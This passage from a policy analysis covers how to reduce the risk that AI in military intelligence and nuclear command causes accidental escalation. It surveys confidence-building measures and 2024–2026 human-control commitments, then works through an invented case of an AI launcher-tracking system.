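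The software can also show users how limited its evidence is. Beside "launcher, 91 per cent", the screen could state that the image is 40 minutes old, that no other sensor has confirmed the identification, and that the tests used to produce the score did not include Belmar's newest decoys. If the screen also named the sources, users could see when two reports rely on the same photograph. But a hurried officer may ignore the extra lines, and an intelligence service may refuse to name a source that the enemy could then find.

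### What rivals could agree on

Some errors are dangerous mainly because of what the other side will think, so one government cannot fix them by itself.

| Measure | Error it addresses | Cost or main objection | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline | Treating an accident as an attack | The other side may not answer, or may not believe the caller | That the line works, but not that the caller is honest |
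| Notice of launches and exercises | Mistaking a test for an attack | A false notice could cover a real attack | Whether each launch matched its notice |
| Separating nuclear from conventional assets | Hitting a nuclear system by mistake | Very expensive, and it shows an attacker where the nuclear assets are | Separate bases and vehicles, but not shared data |
| Agreement on incidents with autonomous systems | Mistaking a malfunction for an order | Neither side will reveal how its software works | How the other side's drones and ships behave |
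| Restraint in tracking nuclear forces | Fear of a disarming strike | Each side gives up useful intelligence | Patrols and large sensor networks, but not algorithms |
| Restraint in entering nuclear networks | Mistaking spying for sabotage | A side that complies may lose warning of an attack | Only the intrusions it finds |

A hotline is cheap, and *RevCon Ended Without Consensus. Risk Reduction Did Not* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports growing support for crisis communication tools such as the institute's own project, CATALINK. Even when the line works, the other side may still decline to talk, as China's defence minister did in February 2023 when the American defence secretary tried to call him after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. The hoax call to Pakistan's president in 2008 is a reason to add a way to verify who is speaking.

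Notification has a longer record. A 1988 agreement requires the United States and Russia, originally the Soviet Union, to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range ballistic missile launches. Such notice has to reach the radar crews, which apparently didn't happen in Russia in 1995. It also has to cover the right weapons. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to announce ballistic missile tests, but that agreement doesn't apply to cruise missiles such as the BrahMos. Advance notice of an accidental launch is impossible, but a duty to report one immediately might have shortened the two days India took to explain its launch publicly.

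The United States cannot realistically separate its nuclear and conventional systems completely, because many of its command systems already serve both purposes. A cheaper option would be to keep new conventional missiles off the vehicles and bases used for nuclear missiles.

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes an Autonomous Incidents Agreement modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Under the 1972 agreement, the American and Soviet navies agreed not to simulate attacks on each other's ships, and their officers met regularly to discuss incidents. The new agreement would give states a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. Arvia could see whether Belmar's drones kept their distance without having to inspect the drones' code, but it would have to take Belmar's word that a drone that came too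 close had malfunctioned.

Limits on tracking are harder to check because satellites can't photograph an improved algorithm. But states can count weapons without tracking them continuously. Under the 1991 START treaty, each side could ask the other, up to seven times a year, to display some of its mobile launchers in the open. This confirmed their numbers, and each side could hide its launchers again afterwards. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, also barred each side from interfering with the satellites the other used for verification. It expired in February 2026 without a successor.

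A ban on entering nuclear command networks would be the hardest to verify. If Belmar detected 30 per cent of intrusions, independently of one another, it would have an 83 per cent chance of catching at least one of five. That might deter a rival that planned to cheat often. But finding none would not prove compliance, and Belmar might discover the first violation in the middle of a crisis. Lin also thinks that restrictions on AI would be difficult to verify, and suggests self-imposed limits instead.

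In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) draws on nuclear history to argue against worst-case thinking about verification and for doing the technical work before a political opening appears. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) accepts that AI changes quickly and that private companies build much of it, but argues that people overstate both obstacles. Armed forces adopt new technology slowly, so an agreement could stay relevant for years. Commercial testing standards are also partly public, which makes them easier to cite in an agreement than those of a classified programme. These arguments are reasonable for drones and decision-support software, but less persuasive for algorithms that track submarines, where secrecy is much of the advantage.

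### Where commitments stand in late 2026

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Scharre and Depp call this a valuable first step. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* lists statements in favour of human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, but none from Israel or North Korea.

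Governments word their commitments to human control differently. In May 2026 the Trump administration promised a human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions. "Informing" could include warning and intelligence, where much of the danger arises, but nobody has defined what it requires. Russia says that human judgement plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces, yet it opposes using the phrase "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition. India promised in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would remain under human control. None of these governments has formally renounced AI launch decisions, according to Perry World House, and no rival can inspect their command systems. Kimball proposes that governments regularly tell a standing group of government experts which AI tools they use and which risks they have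 addressed.

The UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), adopted on 1 December, demands human control and oversight of nuclear command systems. It also urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies on how they will ensure this. It passed by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against it: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that none of the five states recognised as nuclear powers by the Non-Proliferation Treaty voted in favour. Most of the five had already accepted human control in their own words, so they may have objected mainly to outside demands on their command systems.

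The treaty's review conference in May 2026 achieved less. Proposals for human control over nuclear command at first had unusually broad support, according to Sethi and Samudra (2026). InDepthNews (2026) reports that Russia alone opposed such language in earlier drafts, and that the negotiators then dropped it. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed document. The immediate cause was apparently a dispute over American references to Iran's nuclear programme, according to the Arms Control Association's *States Reaffirm Importance of Nonproliferation Treaty, But U.S.-Iran Dispute Blocks Consensus Outcome* (2026). The failure is therefore weak evidence about how much support an agreement on AI could attract.

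On 4 December 2026, the 75 parties to the separate treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to ensure human control. WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026) reports that all nine of those states had boycotted the conference.

Even a government that keeps its promise can start a war by mistake if its information is false. Suppose three officers must approve a warning before it reaches Belmar's president, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of spotting a false one. All three would miss a false warning once in 1,000 times. But suppose they all read the same AI summary, and it misleads all three in one case out of ten. Three people still review each warning, but a false one is 100 times as likely to reach the president. Human control is still worth having because it rules out an automatic launch and allows an officer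 like Petrov to question a warning. That officer also needs evidence from outside the system that made the mistake, and enough time to examine it.

### One system taken through all eight steps

Arvia's army wants to use a new AI system called Waymark to find Belmar's conventional rocket launchers in the island war. Waymark uses radar satellites, drones and stolen data to track Belmar's heavy vehicles. Belmar's 60 nuclear launchers use the same type of lorry as the conventional ones, so Waymark tracks them too. Belmar also keeps one missile submarine at sea. The numbers are invented.

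| Step | What Arvia's analysts find |
|---|---|
| 1. Recoverability | The worst likely error is destroying a nuclear launcher that Waymark has labelled conventional. Belmar might fear for the rest of its force before it believed an explanation. |
| 2. Warning | Waymark also flags launchers that seem about to fire. It catches 95 per cent of real preparations and gives one false alert every 200 days. If the prior is 1 in 10,000 a day, an alert means about a 2 per cent chance of attack. |
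| 3. Retaliatory forces | At any moment, Waymark has a 97 per cent chance of knowing where each launcher is. If its errors are independent, the chance of locating all 60 is about 16 per cent, and the submarine would remain. |
| 4. Deception | A red team's decoys cut the 97 per cent to 80 per cent, which would leave about 12 launchers unlocated. |
| 5. Conventional war | In a test, 20 of 1,000 vehicles that Waymark labelled conventional were nuclear launchers. At that rate, 20 strikes have a one in three chance of hitting at least one. |
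| 6. Cyber operations | Some of the data comes from spyware in the network that dispatches Belmar's launchers. If Belmar found it, the spyware would look like preparation for an attack. |
| 7. People | Of 40 officers who saw a wrong label with only a score, 12 approved the strike. Of another 40 who also saw the data's age and source, 5 did. The difference could still be chance. |
| 8. Safeguards | When a second sensor had to confirm the label, only 1 of 1,000 vehicles in a new test was nuclear. The army would lose 30 per cent of its targets. |

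The analysts' written judgement might read:

> Waymark would make this war more likely to escalate if the army used it as proposed. It cannot support a disarming strike, because it would probably miss at least one launcher and could not find the submarine. The main danger is that Arvia would destroy nuclear launchers while hunting conventional ones, and Belmar would conclude that an attack on its nuclear forces had begun. Confidence in the error rate is fairly high, but confidence about Belmar's response is low. The army should attack a vehicle only after a second sensor has confirmed that it is conventional and an officer has seen the age and source of the data. This would cut the chance of hitting a nuclear launcher in 20 strikes from one in three to about 2 per cent. That estimate rests on only one error in 1,000, so the true chance could be as high as 9 per cent. One brigade should therefore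 use Waymark first, and its commander should halt the strikes if any of them hits a vehicle that nobody can identify. Waymark's alerts should not reach the president as warnings of attack unless the early-warning satellites or radars agree. The intelligence service should stop supplying data from the dispatch network and plan how to remove the spyware without causing alarm. Arvia should also keep its drones away from the nuclear garrisons and tell Belmar so over the hotline. Belmar can check where the drones fly, but not what Waymark does with satellite images, so it may disperse its launchers anyway. The risk would fall if Belmar put its nuclear missiles on a different type of vehicle. It would rise sharply if Belmar's submarine returned to port and Waymark's chance of locating each launcher reached 99.9 per cent, because Waymark would then have about a 94 per cent chance of locating all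 60 at once, and Belmar would have good reason to fear a first strike.
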